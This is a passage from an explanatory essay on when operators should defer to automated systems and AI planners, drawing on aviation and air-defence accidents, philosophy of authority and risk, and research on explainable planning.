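Pilots do not reliably follow TCAS advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) assessed compliance for Eurocontrol using radar recordings from core European airspace. The study covered 365 days and nine million flight hours, according to a presentation of it, *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (2020). FlightGlobal reported that eight seconds after the first advisory, pilots were following only 38% of advisories correctly. They had not followed nearly 24%, and had moved in the opposite direction in response to 33%.

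The 38% may make pilots look worse than they are, because the study counted a climb or descent that was too gentle as "not followed". BFU judged that the Boeing's crew at Überlingen reacted correctly, but eight seconds after the advisory their recorded rate of descent was below 400 feet per minute, so they might have failed the eight-second test too. Slow reactions are a less convincing explanation for pilots who go the wrong way, which Eurocontrol regards as the most critical failure. Eurocontrol acknowledged that its study could not directly determine whether non-compliance had made flying less safe.

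Requiring pilots to comply is evidently not enough to make them do so. Airbus offers an autopilot function that helps crews fly the manoeuvre.

### When the aircraft pulls up by itself

On many F-16s and on the F-35, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from the pilot and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed Auto GCAS with the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. AFRL says the system uses GPS and a digital map of the terrain, and starts the recovery "at the last instant".

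This timing avoids most conflicts with the pilot, because a pilot who sees the ground coming will normally have pulled up already. The system can also help a pilot who is unable to make any judgement. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness in an F-16 under high acceleration and survived because the system flew the recovery.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. AFRL also claims the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Both organisations have an interest in reporting success, and a count of saves doesn't measure how often the system pulled up unnecessarily. But a pilot seconds from the ground has little to lose from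 an unneeded climb, so even a fair number of false alarms would probably be worth accepting.

### Two systems that people should have been able to stop

On the Boeing 737 MAX, following the automation would have been fatal. A flight-control software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, false readings from a sensor set it off repeatedly, and the planes crashed despite the crews' efforts to counter it. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, concerns these crashes.

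Boeing had assumed in its safety assessments that pilots would correct such a movement immediately, but its own design made the override hard to use. A procedure for overriding MCAS existed, but according to the NTSB report, as quoted by Aerospace America, the combination of alerts and indications did not prompt the pilots to carry it out immediately. The NTSB was concerned that the crews' responses did not match Boeing's assumption, and that American certification guidance gave no clear direction on how to allow for several alerts at once. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* adds that Boeing had rejected an indicator light for MCAS.

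According to CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, Patriot air-defence units shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The software had classified friendly aircraft as attacking missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that three crew members died. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

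The board accepted that this approach would be needed in a heavy missile attack, and Patriot did stop at least eight of the nine missiles it engaged. But those nine missiles appeared among 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate could be deadly. Suppose the software made two million observations of friendly aircraft and mistook one for a missile once in a million observations. It would produce two false alarms alongside nine real missiles, and 2/11, or 18%, of its engagements would be against friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same rate for the war. An operator could therefore have good reason to doubt a missile report, even knowing that the software almost never misidentified a friendly aircraft.

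The board recommended giving operators more control, but that alone might not have saved the aircraft. The electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and weak communications left some batteries with little outside information. So operators who doubted the software often had nothing reliable to check it against.

### What would justify a duty to follow?

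An organisation has a reason to require operators to obey the machine if they have too little time to judge its decision, or if other people depend on them to comply. Both reasons apply to TCAS, but only the first applies to Auto GCAS, because no other pilot needs to coordinate with it.

Neither reason makes the machine's choice more likely to be right. Patriot operators under missile attack also had very little time. Requiring operators to follow the machine is reasonable only if four further conditions hold.

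Operators should have to follow the machine against their own judgement only when its task is narrow. TCAS chooses between climbing and descending to prevent one kind of accident, and does not account for fuel or punctuality. The system must also have proved reliable at that task under conditions similar to those in which it will be used. Patriot's record against missiles was little evidence of how it would perform in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

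A machine that operators must follow against their own judgement needs independent sensing, so that the mistake it is supposed to catch does not also corrupt its data. TCAS tracks the other aircraft without using the controller's radar, which is why it could detect a conflict that the controller had missed. Its independence is limited, because it cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off.

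Finally, operators must have a known way to override the machine that they can use under pressure. Pilots can learn the TCAS exceptions before they fly, whereas the 737 MAX crews had to recognise the right procedure while attending to several alerts at once.

The ambulance dispatcher, the stock manager and the drone supervisor are in weaker positions than a pilot with a TCAS warning.

| Condition | Ambulance route | Stock order | Drone route |
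|---|---|---|---|
| Window too short for judgement | Yes, about ten seconds | No, most of a day | Only if the supervisor is busy |
| Others rely on compliance | The crew, and perhaps other crews | Other warehouses, but he can warn them | Possibly other aircraft nearby |
| Narrow task | Partly | No | No |
| Reliability tested in these conditions | Easier for ordinary calls than rare ones | Difficult in a shortage | Only with tests in similar weather |
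| Independent sensing | No, it depends on a traffic feed | No, it depends on company records | Perhaps, with its own wind sensors |
| Known way out | Turning back, which costs minutes | Correcting a later order | Landing or diverting, if a safe site is near |

The dispatcher comes closest to having to follow the machine against her own judgement. Her employer could reasonably tell her to follow the ring-road route unless she has a specific fact that the planner lacks, such as the radio report of the overturned lorry. It should also decide beforehand which instruction the crew must follow if hers conflicts with the one on the ambulance's screen. At Überlingen, the two crews resolved such a conflict differently, one following the controller and the other its collision-avoidance system.

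The stock manager has time to investigate, and his planning system has to balance storage costs against shortages, so there is little reason to require him to accept its order. His employer could still ask for a second opinion before he makes a large change.

The drone supervisor's duty to follow the machine should depend on which function produced the instruction. If her aircraft carry a separate, well-tested collision-avoidance system that coordinates with other aircraft, she should let it work. That gives her no reason to accept a route through rain and gusting wind from the route planner, even though both instructions come from the same aircraft.

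Planners that learn from data have particular trouble meeting the condition of tested reliability. Eurocontrol could rerun the Überlingen encounter and confirm that TCAS had behaved as its designers intended. A route planner faces a much wider range of situations, and good results in ordinary ones may not carry over to unusual ones. Waymo's procedure for dark traffic signals, for example, worked in small outages but caused a backlog in a large one. Retraining can also change how a planner behaves, so tests of one version may not apply to the next. An ambulance service could test each version before requiring dispatchers to follow it, or require them to follow only a small part that never changes, such as a fixed rule for which of two ambulances gives way on a single-lane bridge.

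## Do operators owe the system deference, and who may choose the risk?

An ambulance service can order its dispatchers to follow the planner, and most of them would probably comply to keep their jobs. That does not settle whether they ought to follow it when they think it is wrong. The usual argument that they should rests on three premises:

1. On calls of this kind, the planner picks the better route more often than the dispatcher does.
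2. She will therefore do better by always following it than by judging each call herself.
3. Nothing that matters about this particular call is missing from the planner's data, constraints or objective.

If all three are true, and only the result matters, she should follow the planner on this call.

### Is the planner more reliable?

A planner can outperform a dispatcher over a year and still do worse on the decisions where they disagree. In the first car-parts experiment, merchants' overrides lost money overall but made money on new parts. The argument for deference therefore depends on the planner's record in similar disagreements, which the service would have to track separately.

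*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) raises the more basic objection that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise, and that high accuracy alone does not oblige people to rely on them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks some AI systems already serve as authorities, because an authority must be in a better position to know but need not have beliefs. This seems right for a dispatcher, who can rely on a speedometer without thinking it an expert. But Lange expects few current systems to qualify. He asks for sustained accuracy, continuing reliability checks, and a way for users to notice when they should stop deferring.

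### Should the planner's answer replace the dispatcher's own?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out the two main conditions in Raz's answer. First, people must comply better with the reasons they already have by following the authority than by acting on those reasons directly. Second, choosing well on the matter must be more important than choosing for oneself. For example, a dispatcher already has a reason to get the ambulance to the patient quickly, and choosing the road herself has little value if she chooses a slower one.

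Raz holds that an authority's directive replaces the reasons it was meant to take into account, much as a court's judgment ends the argument between the parties. In Placani's example, a yacht club's board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who follows the rule does not reconsider it whenever the marina looks empty, because the board has already weighed the arguments for and against it.

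A planner differs somewhat from the board. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act, from theoretical ones, whose judgements, such as a doctor's diagnosis, are reasons to believe. The planner's route is closer to a diagnosis, and becomes an instruction only because the employer makes it one. Raz also requires directives to rest mainly on reasons that apply to the people who receive them. A stock manager has reason to consider both storage costs and the hospitals' patients, so a planner that nearly ignores the patients has only weak authority over him.

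The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's idea from action to belief. On her view, an authority's opinion should replace a person's own reasons for or against a belief. The main support is a "track-record" argument. Suppose a planner picks the better of two routes on 900 of 1,000 calls, and a dispatcher working alone does so on 700. If the dispatcher uses the planner but follows her own judgement on a fifth of the calls, chosen at random, she will take the better route about 860 times instead of 900.

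Other philosophers, including Jennifer Lackey, hold that an expert's opinion should carry a lot of weight but should not cancel everything else a person knows. In this example, the two views agree about which route is probably faster. If the dispatcher and the planner make mistakes independently, they disagree on 340 calls, and the planner is right on 270 of them. The two views can still recommend different actions, because following a wrong plan may do more harm than overriding a correct one.

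A dispatcher who has replaced her own opinion with the planner's puts the chance that its route is wrong at 10%. One who weighs both opinions puts it at 70/340, or about 21%, when they disagree. With the losses used earlier, 20 minutes for following a wrong plan and 4 for overriding a right one, she should override when that chance is above one in six. Overriding in all 340 disagreements would save 70 × 20 − 270 × 4 = 320 minutes. The saving disappears if she and the planner make the same mistakes often enough. If both are wrong on 50 of the 1,000 calls instead of 30, the chance that the planner is wrong in a disagreement falls to exactly one in six.

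The service therefore cannot decide on principle alone whether the planner's decision should replace the dispatcher's judgment or be weighed alongside it. It also needs to know how often dispatchers are right when the planner is wrong.

Placani objects that people often can't know whether an authority meets Raz's conditions, so at most they have reason to act as if it does. That may be all an employer needs. The dispatcher can send the ambulance by the ring road while doubting the choice, and her doubt may help her notice a radio report. Placani also notes that it can be unclear what counts as complying better with reason. This matters less for routes, which the service can compare by travel time, than for a shortage of infusion fluid, where people disagree about what a better allocation would be.

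Lackey worries that deference can trap people with a bad authority, because they stop using the judgement that would expose it. Lange thinks AI makes this worse. A human expert may hesitate or contradict herself, but a wrong route looks the same on the screen as a right one. Hexsel defends a narrower version of the replacement view that lets people disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases. Hexsel argues that this version does not leave people at the mercy of a predatory authority.

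### Is anything missing from this case?

Lange recommends weighing the AI's output together with one's own reasons, but his detailed rule is to defer unless one of four exceptions applies:

- The question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved itself, as when a flood closes half the town.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors. For example, the planner may have sent three crews to the same closed bridge this week.
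- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not take into account, such as the report of the overturned lorry.

For ordinary decisions, this rule works much like Hexsel's limited replacement. The last exception is a problem because a dispatcher can nearly always think of something the planner might have missed.

Lange hopes that looking for exceptions will keep experts from losing their skills. That may be optimistic for a dispatcher who finds one exception every 20 shifts. She would probably need regular practice at choosing routes without the planner.

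Some considerations lie outside the planner's authority even when its data are complete. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manager's instructions settle whether some other task would be more efficient, but not whether the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. Similarly, a dispatcher might accept the planner's travel time estimates and still refuse to send a crew across a bridge she knows is unsafe, even though the planner lists it as open.

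### Who takes the blame?

Even if following the planner gives better results, a dispatcher may object that she will take the blame when it is wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares operators in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had limited control over, and this protects the technology.

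Elish begins with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. The automatic systems shut the reactor down, but a relief valve stuck open and water drained out. Some backup pipes were useless because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. Operators had to infer the amount of cooling water from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps.

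That override was a mistake, and it made the accident much worse. But Elish argues that the operators acted on false information from the control room, and that managers had known about the clogging for weeks. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

Her next case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The stall warning then misled the crew, because it stopped at very steep angles, where the computer treated the readings as invalid, and started again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on this model and had not yet replaced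 those on this aircraft.

Certification rules help shift blame towards the operator. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover itself causes the accident, certification does not cover the failure, and only the pilot appears to be at fault.

Elish expected self-driving cars to create the same problem. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. The local police chief said early on that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. The driver was looking down, perhaps at a video, so she may have deserved some of the blame. But Elish argues that the company had given her a job that people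 do badly, watching a machine and taking over at the last moment.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and investigators had months to find the fault before the press reported it. The blame went to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that operators are most exposed to blame just after a highly publicised accident. She chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they do not show how common it is.

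People may also use machines to escape blame. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment suggesting that decision-makers can rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. A manager who bought a dispatch system may feel less guilty because software chose the route, while reporters blame the dispatcher who confirmed it.

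This argument does not require the service to give dispatchers the final say. The service could instead order them to follow the planner, with the service accepting responsibility in writing for the routes they follow. It would be unfair to require dispatchers to obey and still blame them for the results.

### Do people have to agree to a risk?

Patients and residents run risks that other people choose for them. *Ethical risk for AI* (2025) argues that people who depend on someone else's decisions about an AI system can be wronged when the decision-maker neglects their responsibilities. It does not limit this claim to the system's users. One might conclude that nobody should face a planner's risks without consent.

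It is hard to find that consent. Political philosophers have long debated whether people consent to a government by living under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises A. John Simmons's conditions for such tacit consent: everyone must understand the behaviour as consent, it must be clear how and when to give it, giving it must be easy, and refusing must not be too harmful. A man with chest pain who calls an ambulance does not meet the last condition, because he can refuse the planner's route only by going without an ambulance. David Hume compared people in this position to a passenger who was carried aboard a ship and can leave only by jumping into a stormy sea. A resident under a drone corridor has not even made a call that could be taken as consent.

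Requiring everyone's actual consent would go too far, since one household could then stop deliveries to every hospital in the region. Philosophers who reject consent theory argue that some aims are urgent enough to justify imposing duties on people who have not consented. Their argument is about states, but it could also apply to an ambulance service or the transport of blood samples. It would be much weaker for a company delivering takeaway food by drone.

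If the operators of a drone service cannot get everyone's consent, they should at least be able to justify the risk to the people who face it. How the risk is distributed matters as well as its total. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, gives the example of two people, one of whom will inevitably suffer harm. Tossing a coin to decide who is harmed seems fairer than letting the harm fall on a particular person for certain, although the expected harm is the same. A planner that minimises total risk might send every flight over the same street. Residents there could reasonably ask the service to rotate its routes, even if no alternative is safer overall.

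That request is about how to share a risk, which prediction cannot settle. Similarly, a planner might forecast shortages perfectly even if nobody has decided how much a hospital should spend to avoid delaying one treatment. Neither the planner's accuracy nor the stock manager's experience confers the authority to decide that. If the manager overrides the order because he would spend more, he replaces one value judgement with another, and the hospitals may not have agreed to either.

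### Nine minutes, or forty

Choosing how much risk to accept is also partly a value judgement. Suppose an ambulance can take one of two routes. The road over the level crossing takes 9 minutes with 95% probability and 40 minutes if the barriers fail. The other road always takes 12. The crossing has the lower average, at

0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 40 = 10.55 minutes.

A planner that minimises average travel time will choose the crossing, but a patient might prefer a guaranteed 12-minute wait even if he accepts all the planner's figures.

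One possible reason is that harm is not proportional to minutes. If a 40-minute wait is as bad for the patient as 100 ordinary minutes, the crossing is on average as bad as 13.55 ordinary minutes, and the planner should avoid it too. The same holds whenever the wait is as bad as more than 69 ordinary minutes. In this case the planner's objective is wrong and the service should correct it, because the patient's preference doesn't reflect a different attitude to risk.

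The patient may also dislike the gamble itself, even after the planner has counted the harm correctly. Thoma calls this "pure" risk aversion. Standard decision theory, as designers of AI systems usually apply it, has no room for it, because it tells them to maximise the average value of the outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a theory that permits it. Her theory takes the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that reflects the person's attitude to risk. If p is the chance of the better outcome and r(p) is the weight, the crossing counts as

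40 − r(0.95) × 31 minutes.

A risk-neutral person uses the probability as the weight and gets 10.55 minutes again. A cautious person gives the good outcome less weight. If his weight is the square of the probability, r(0.95) is 0.9025 and the crossing counts as 12.02 minutes, so he would slightly prefer the 12-minute road. On Buchak's theory, neither person is irrational.

The fleet manager faces the same choice between two roads a thousand times. Taking the crossing every time would save 1,450 minutes in total, but about 50 patients would wait 40 minutes. The table shows the probability that the crossing would be slower in total, assuming delays on different calls are independent.

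| Number of calls | Chance that the crossing is slower in total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | Less than one in a million |

The chance rises at first because one failure in ten calls is enough to cancel the savings. Over a thousand calls, the manager's risk almost disappears, but each patient still faces the full risk.

Thoma makes this point with a rescue centre that can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, and she doesn't think that is irrational or immoral. But if a designer has to make 100 such choices at once, always taking the safe option saves 100 people, while always taking the chance saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Always taking the safe option therefore seems unreasonable at that scale.

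She concludes that designers have to decide whom a machine is choosing for. If it acts for individuals, it should sometimes avoid gambles as they would, perhaps through a setting that each user can adjust. If it acts for those who control many machines at once, such as designers or regulators, it should choose the option with the best average outcome. The cautious design will almost certainly do worse in total, but the other design imposes gambles that some people reasonably reject.

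This conflict differs from the one in Braess's traffic example, where a router could shorten everyone's journey by keeping all drivers off the new link. Sending every ambulance over the crossing leaves each patient with the same gamble as before, so a cautious patient has no reason to welcome the general policy.

Thoma's calculation also depends on the delays being independent. If one power failure can close the crossing all afternoon, the delays will happen together, and averaging over a thousand calls will smooth them out much less. The fleet manager then has a reason to be cautious too.

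The dispatcher is in some ways closer to the manager than to the patient. She sends ambulances many times a week, so her patients would lose time overall if she always avoided gambles. She might understandably dislike the crossing because she would find a 40-minute delay hard to live with, but the patient bears the risk. She could also choose the steady road on his behalf. Thoma cites Buchak's principle that someone choosing for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should use the most cautious of the reasonable attitudes. If the dispatcher applied it to every call, she would give up the whole 1,450 minutes.

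An emergency service has a good case for going by the average, since it answers to all its patients and can't ask each of them in time. But it should accept responsibility for the bad outcomes. As Thoma points out, it is unfair to hold an individual user responsible for a choice that makes sense only across many cases. Otherwise, a dispatcher who follows the policy on the day the barriers fail would become another crumple zone, taking the blame for the service's choice.

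### Deciding, objecting and being told

The planner's reliability gives the dispatcher a strong reason to accept its choice on ordinary calls. That reason no longer holds when she has decisive information that the planner lacks, so she then has a right to decide for herself. She does not have that right in the middle of a call just because she dislikes the service's policy on risk. She can object to the policy beforehand, and the service should answer her.

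Some philosophers would give the dispatcher more freedom. Robert Paul Wolff argued that people must always act on their own moral judgement and so can never owe anyone obedience. Someone who finds this too strong can still accept that she may refuse to take part in a plan she believes is seriously wrong. But refusing to carry out a plan is different from choosing another one for the patient. If she refuses, someone else has to be ready to take over the call at once.

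A patient has the best claim to choose the risk when he bears most of it, there is time to ask him, and his choice does little harm to others. A man who has booked transport to a routine appointment could choose the more predictable road, but a man in cardiac arrest cannot. He or his family can still ask afterwards why the route was chosen.

Residents under a drone's flight path have time to object before the next flight. The service owes them an answer, and a change if they are right, but it does not owe each of them a veto. If a storm forces a drone over their street without warning, the service may only be able to tell them what happened and why.

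## Do explanations help an operator find a bad plan?

An operator can sometimes ask for an explanation of a plan while there is still time to change it. Researchers in automated planning have developed several methods for producing such explanations. Most of these methods calculate the explanation from the planner's own data and objective, so a false record in that data can make the explanation wrong as well as the plan.

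### What people ask about a plan

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, list six questions that planning software should be able to answer. The first four are why it chose an action, why it did not choose another, why its choice is more efficient, safer or cheaper, and why something can't be done. The last two arise while a plan is under way, and are why the plan has to change now and why it doesn't. A drone supervisor who sees the wind rise while the route stays the same would ask the last question.

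For *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) collected 168 questions from 15 people who watched videos of three plans. About 90% of the questions were contrastive, like the dispatcher's "why not the town centre?" The participants already knew the rules the planner followed, so newcomers may ask different things. When engineers first automated oil drilling with a planner, users mostly asked general questions to check that its model was correct. Once they trusted it, they asked about particular actions.

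### Solving the problem again

To answer a contrastive question, the software turns the operator's alternative into a constraint, solves the problem again, and shows the two plans side by side. The operator can then ask another question, which adds a further constraint.

In an invented example, a van leaves a medical warehouse at 8:00 with deliveries for four places on the road around a lake. Going clockwise, the pharmacy is 5 minutes from the warehouse, the laboratory another 15, the clinic another 10, and the hospital another 15. The warehouse is 15 minutes past the hospital, so the full circle takes an hour to drive. Each delivery takes 5 minutes. The van must reach the hospital by 8:35 and the laboratory between 8:20 and 9:00.

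The planner looks for the route that brings the van back earliest, and sends the van anticlockwise. The driver asks why the pharmacy, the nearest stop, comes last instead of first.

With the pharmacy fixed as the first stop, the other three stops can be visited in six orders. In four of them, the van reaches the hospital too late. In the fifth, it goes to the hospital, the clinic and then the laboratory, arriving at 9:05, after the laboratory has closed. In the only order left, the van drives past the clinic to reach the laboratory before it closes, then turns back.

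| | Planner's route | Pharmacy first |
|---|---|---|
| First stop | Hospital, 8:15 | Pharmacy, 8:05 |
| Second stop | Clinic, 8:35 | Hospital, 8:30 |
| Third stop | Laboratory, 8:50 | Laboratory, 9:00 |
| Fourth stop | Pharmacy, 9:10 | Clinic, 9:15 |
| Back at the warehouse | 9:20 | 9:50 |

The driver now knows that his idea adds 30 minutes, but not why. In *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (2026), Krarup, Coles and colleagues tested software that looks for the cause by removing details from both versions of the problem until the two plans are equally good. Without the laboratory's time window, the van could start at the pharmacy and return at 9:30, which would close two-thirds of the gap. Without the hospital's deadline, it could go clockwise and return at 9:20, which would close the whole gap, so the hospital's deadline is the better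 explanation.

Setting every travel time to zero would also make the two plans equal, but the driver would learn nothing from it. The method therefore gives priority to details that can be removed without changing the cost of the original plan. A study of how people explain such differences found that people also prefer these details.

Knowing the deadline lets the driver check it. Suppose the hospital moved it to 9:30 last week and nobody updated the planner. Starting at the pharmacy would then cause no problem, and the driver could confirm the new deadline with a phone call. The two timetables alone would not have revealed the error, because the software calculates both from the outdated deadline. UPS's route-building game had the same weakness.

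Comparing two plans on the planner's own measure can also hide a poor objective, so Fox and colleagues suggest scoring both on a different measure. For example, a stock manager could compare two orders by how many hospital requests each leaves unfilled, and might find that the cheaper order does much worse.

They also warn that a planner may include the suggested action and then undo it. For example, the van might stop at the pharmacy, unload nothing, and return to the original route. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their 2021 method does not guarantee that a suggested action serves any purpose in the new plan.

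### A question can improve the plan

Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018), in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, point out that a person's suggestion may lead to a better plan, even if the person has no information that the planner lacks. On a large problem, the planner may not find the best plan in the time allowed, and a new constraint may steer it towards a better one.

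Krarup and colleagues found many such improvements when they tested 840 randomly generated questions on standard planning problems. In one problem about moving and stacking crates, a forced change shortened the plan by about a third. So asking a question can expose a bad plan even when the person asking had no particular reason to doubt it.

Answering a question usually took less than four seconds longer than making the original plan, but the software failed to answer 86 of the questions within its limit of three or six minutes. Finding the cause of a difference takes longer. In the 2026 tests, finding the first suitable cause took an average of 218 to 323 seconds, depending on the search method. A dispatcher with ten seconds can hardly use either technique. A drone supervisor might get the comparison in time, and a stock manager has time for both.

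The 2021 software offers a fixed set of question forms. A language model could let the driver ask in his own words, but it might translate his question into the wrong constraint and give him a precise answer to a different question. The system should therefore show him the constraint along with the answer.

### Where the operator's model differs from the planner's

Chakraborti and colleagues proposed a second approach in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), which is to find the false or missing belief that makes a plan surprising. The software compares its own model with its estimate of the person's model, then suggests changes to the person's model that would make the plan optimal there too. A 2018 study of the same name describes making as few changes as possible.

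Suppose the driver believes that the pharmacy closes at 9:00, so the planned arrival at 9:10 looks like a mistake. According to the planner's records, the pharmacy now stays open until noon. The driver also hasn't heard about the hospital's deadline. The software only needs to tell him the pharmacy's hours, because once he knows them, no other route will look shorter to him than the planner's.

But he now thinks going clockwise would be just as good, when it would get him to the hospital at 9:00, 25 minutes late. The shortest explanation that justifies a plan can leave out the fact he needs in order to change it safely.

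The driver may also be right about the pharmacy. If he saw a new notice on its door yesterday, accepting the explanation would mean replacing a true belief with a false one. The explanation still shows him which record to dispute, but whether that helps depends on whether his employer treats the disagreement as an open question or assumes he is wrong.

The method also needs a reasonably good model of what the driver believes. According to the 2018 study, such a model is hard to use even when the software has one, because people's reasoning and preferences are difficult to capture.

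### Which goals cannot be met together

Sometimes the operator wants a plan that does not exist. To explain why a planner can't achieve a set of desirable goals, Eifler and colleagues (2022), as summarised by Krarup and colleagues, examine what happens when some constraints are relaxed. Suppose the driver has four goals: to start at the pharmacy, keep the first appointment, keep the second appointment and be back by 9:30. He can achieve any three of them, but not all four.

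| What he gives up | Earliest return |
|---|---|
| Starting at the pharmacy | 9:20 |
| The hospital's deadline | 9:20 |
| The laboratory's closing time | 9:30 |
| Returning by 9:30 | 9:50 |

This table offers a choice instead of a refusal and shows whom the driver would have to ask. The laboratory, for example, might agree to stay open for another five minutes. If a constraint turns out to be a habit that somebody once entered as a rule, the operator has found an error in the planner.

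With four stops, the software can check all 24 possible sequences and prove that no plan meets every demand. A UPS driver's 140 stops can be arranged in too many sequences to check them all. Fox and colleagues note that planning programs are usually not very good at proving that a problem has no solution, so a failed search may mean only that the software ran out of time. The screen should distinguish "no plan exists" from "no plan found".

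### When an explanation only makes people agree

Krarup and colleagues report that participants who used their software quickly reached the plans they wanted. That doesn't show that those plans were better, and experiments on simpler kinds of AI advice give reason to be careful about assuming they were.

Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied three tasks, including the law-school questions discussed earlier, in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. People did better with the AI's help, but explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

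This effect is easy to mistake for success, as the ambulance example shows. An explanation could make the dispatchers half as likely to reject any plan without changing anything else.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plans caught | 60% | 30% |
| Right plans rejected | 20% | 10% |
| Minutes gained per call, reviewing every call | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Minutes gained per flagged call | +1.26 | +0.38 |

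When dispatchers review every call, the explanation slightly improves the result, because 95% of the plans are right and dispatchers wrongly override fewer of them. On flagged calls, where one plan in five is wrong, the explanation removes most of the benefit of review. A trial that measured only average response times across all calls would make the explanation look helpful, even though dispatchers had become half as likely to catch a bad plan.

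In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to make people think before agreeing with an AI. Some of their 199 participants had to make a decision before they saw the AI's suggestion. Others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A stock manager could easily write down his own order before seeing the planner's, but a dispatcher with ten seconds to decide would use up that time doing the same.

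An explanation is more likely to expose an error if it names a fact the operator can check independently, and if checking it is quicker than working out the whole plan. For example, a dispatcher can compare "A lane in the town centre has been closed for roadworks since Monday" with what crews have told her, whereas "The ring road is faster" only repeats the planner's conclusion.

### Another result, or a wrong one?

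Much of the research outside planning concerns counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the result. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. This explanation is useful if she accepts the decision and wants a different one next year. Freiesleben and colleagues (2026) and Huang and Grote (2026) argue that it is much less useful if she thinks the bank made a mistake.

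Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate the difficulty using the widely accepted rule that very similar applicants should get the same decision. Suppose a bank rejects someone who earns $40,000 but would approve an otherwise identical person who earns $40,100. If the rule applies, one of the decisions is wrong, but the mistake could be the approval. The rule may also not apply, because a small difference can justify different decisions, as when a bank refuses a 17-year-old and approves an 18-year-old.

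They reach a similar conclusion about LIME, a method that approximates a model near one case with a simple formula. LIME might show that asking for a larger loan raises an applicant's chances of approval, which seems absurd. Such a result can reveal that the model's estimates are inaccurate for some similar applications, but its decision about this applicant may still be right.

In the first section's example, the planner estimated 14 minutes for the central route because of roadworks and 11 for the ring road. A counterfactual explanation would be that the planner would have chosen the central route if its estimate for that route had been more than three minutes shorter. If the dispatcher knows that the roadworks ended last night, which takes six minutes off the central route, she can see from this explanation that her information is enough to change the plan. Without that knowledge, the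 explanation wouldn't show her that the ring road is the wrong choice.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify better grounds for reversing a decision, including the overruling evidence described earlier, incorrect input data, and disagreement between equally good models. They want people to be able to see the data the system has recorded about them and rerun the system with corrected values. A stock manager who changes 400 cartons back to 400 bags is making this kind of correction.

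Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about particular cases. Suppose that seven of ten such models choose the ring road and three choose the centre. Three models are wrong if the ring road is right, and seven are wrong if the centre is right. A model picked at random from the ten therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this route.

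That figure is a good reason to flag the call for review, though it does not show the dispatcher which route to take. The figure also depends on sound data. If all ten models use the same outdated traffic feed, they may agree on the wrong road.

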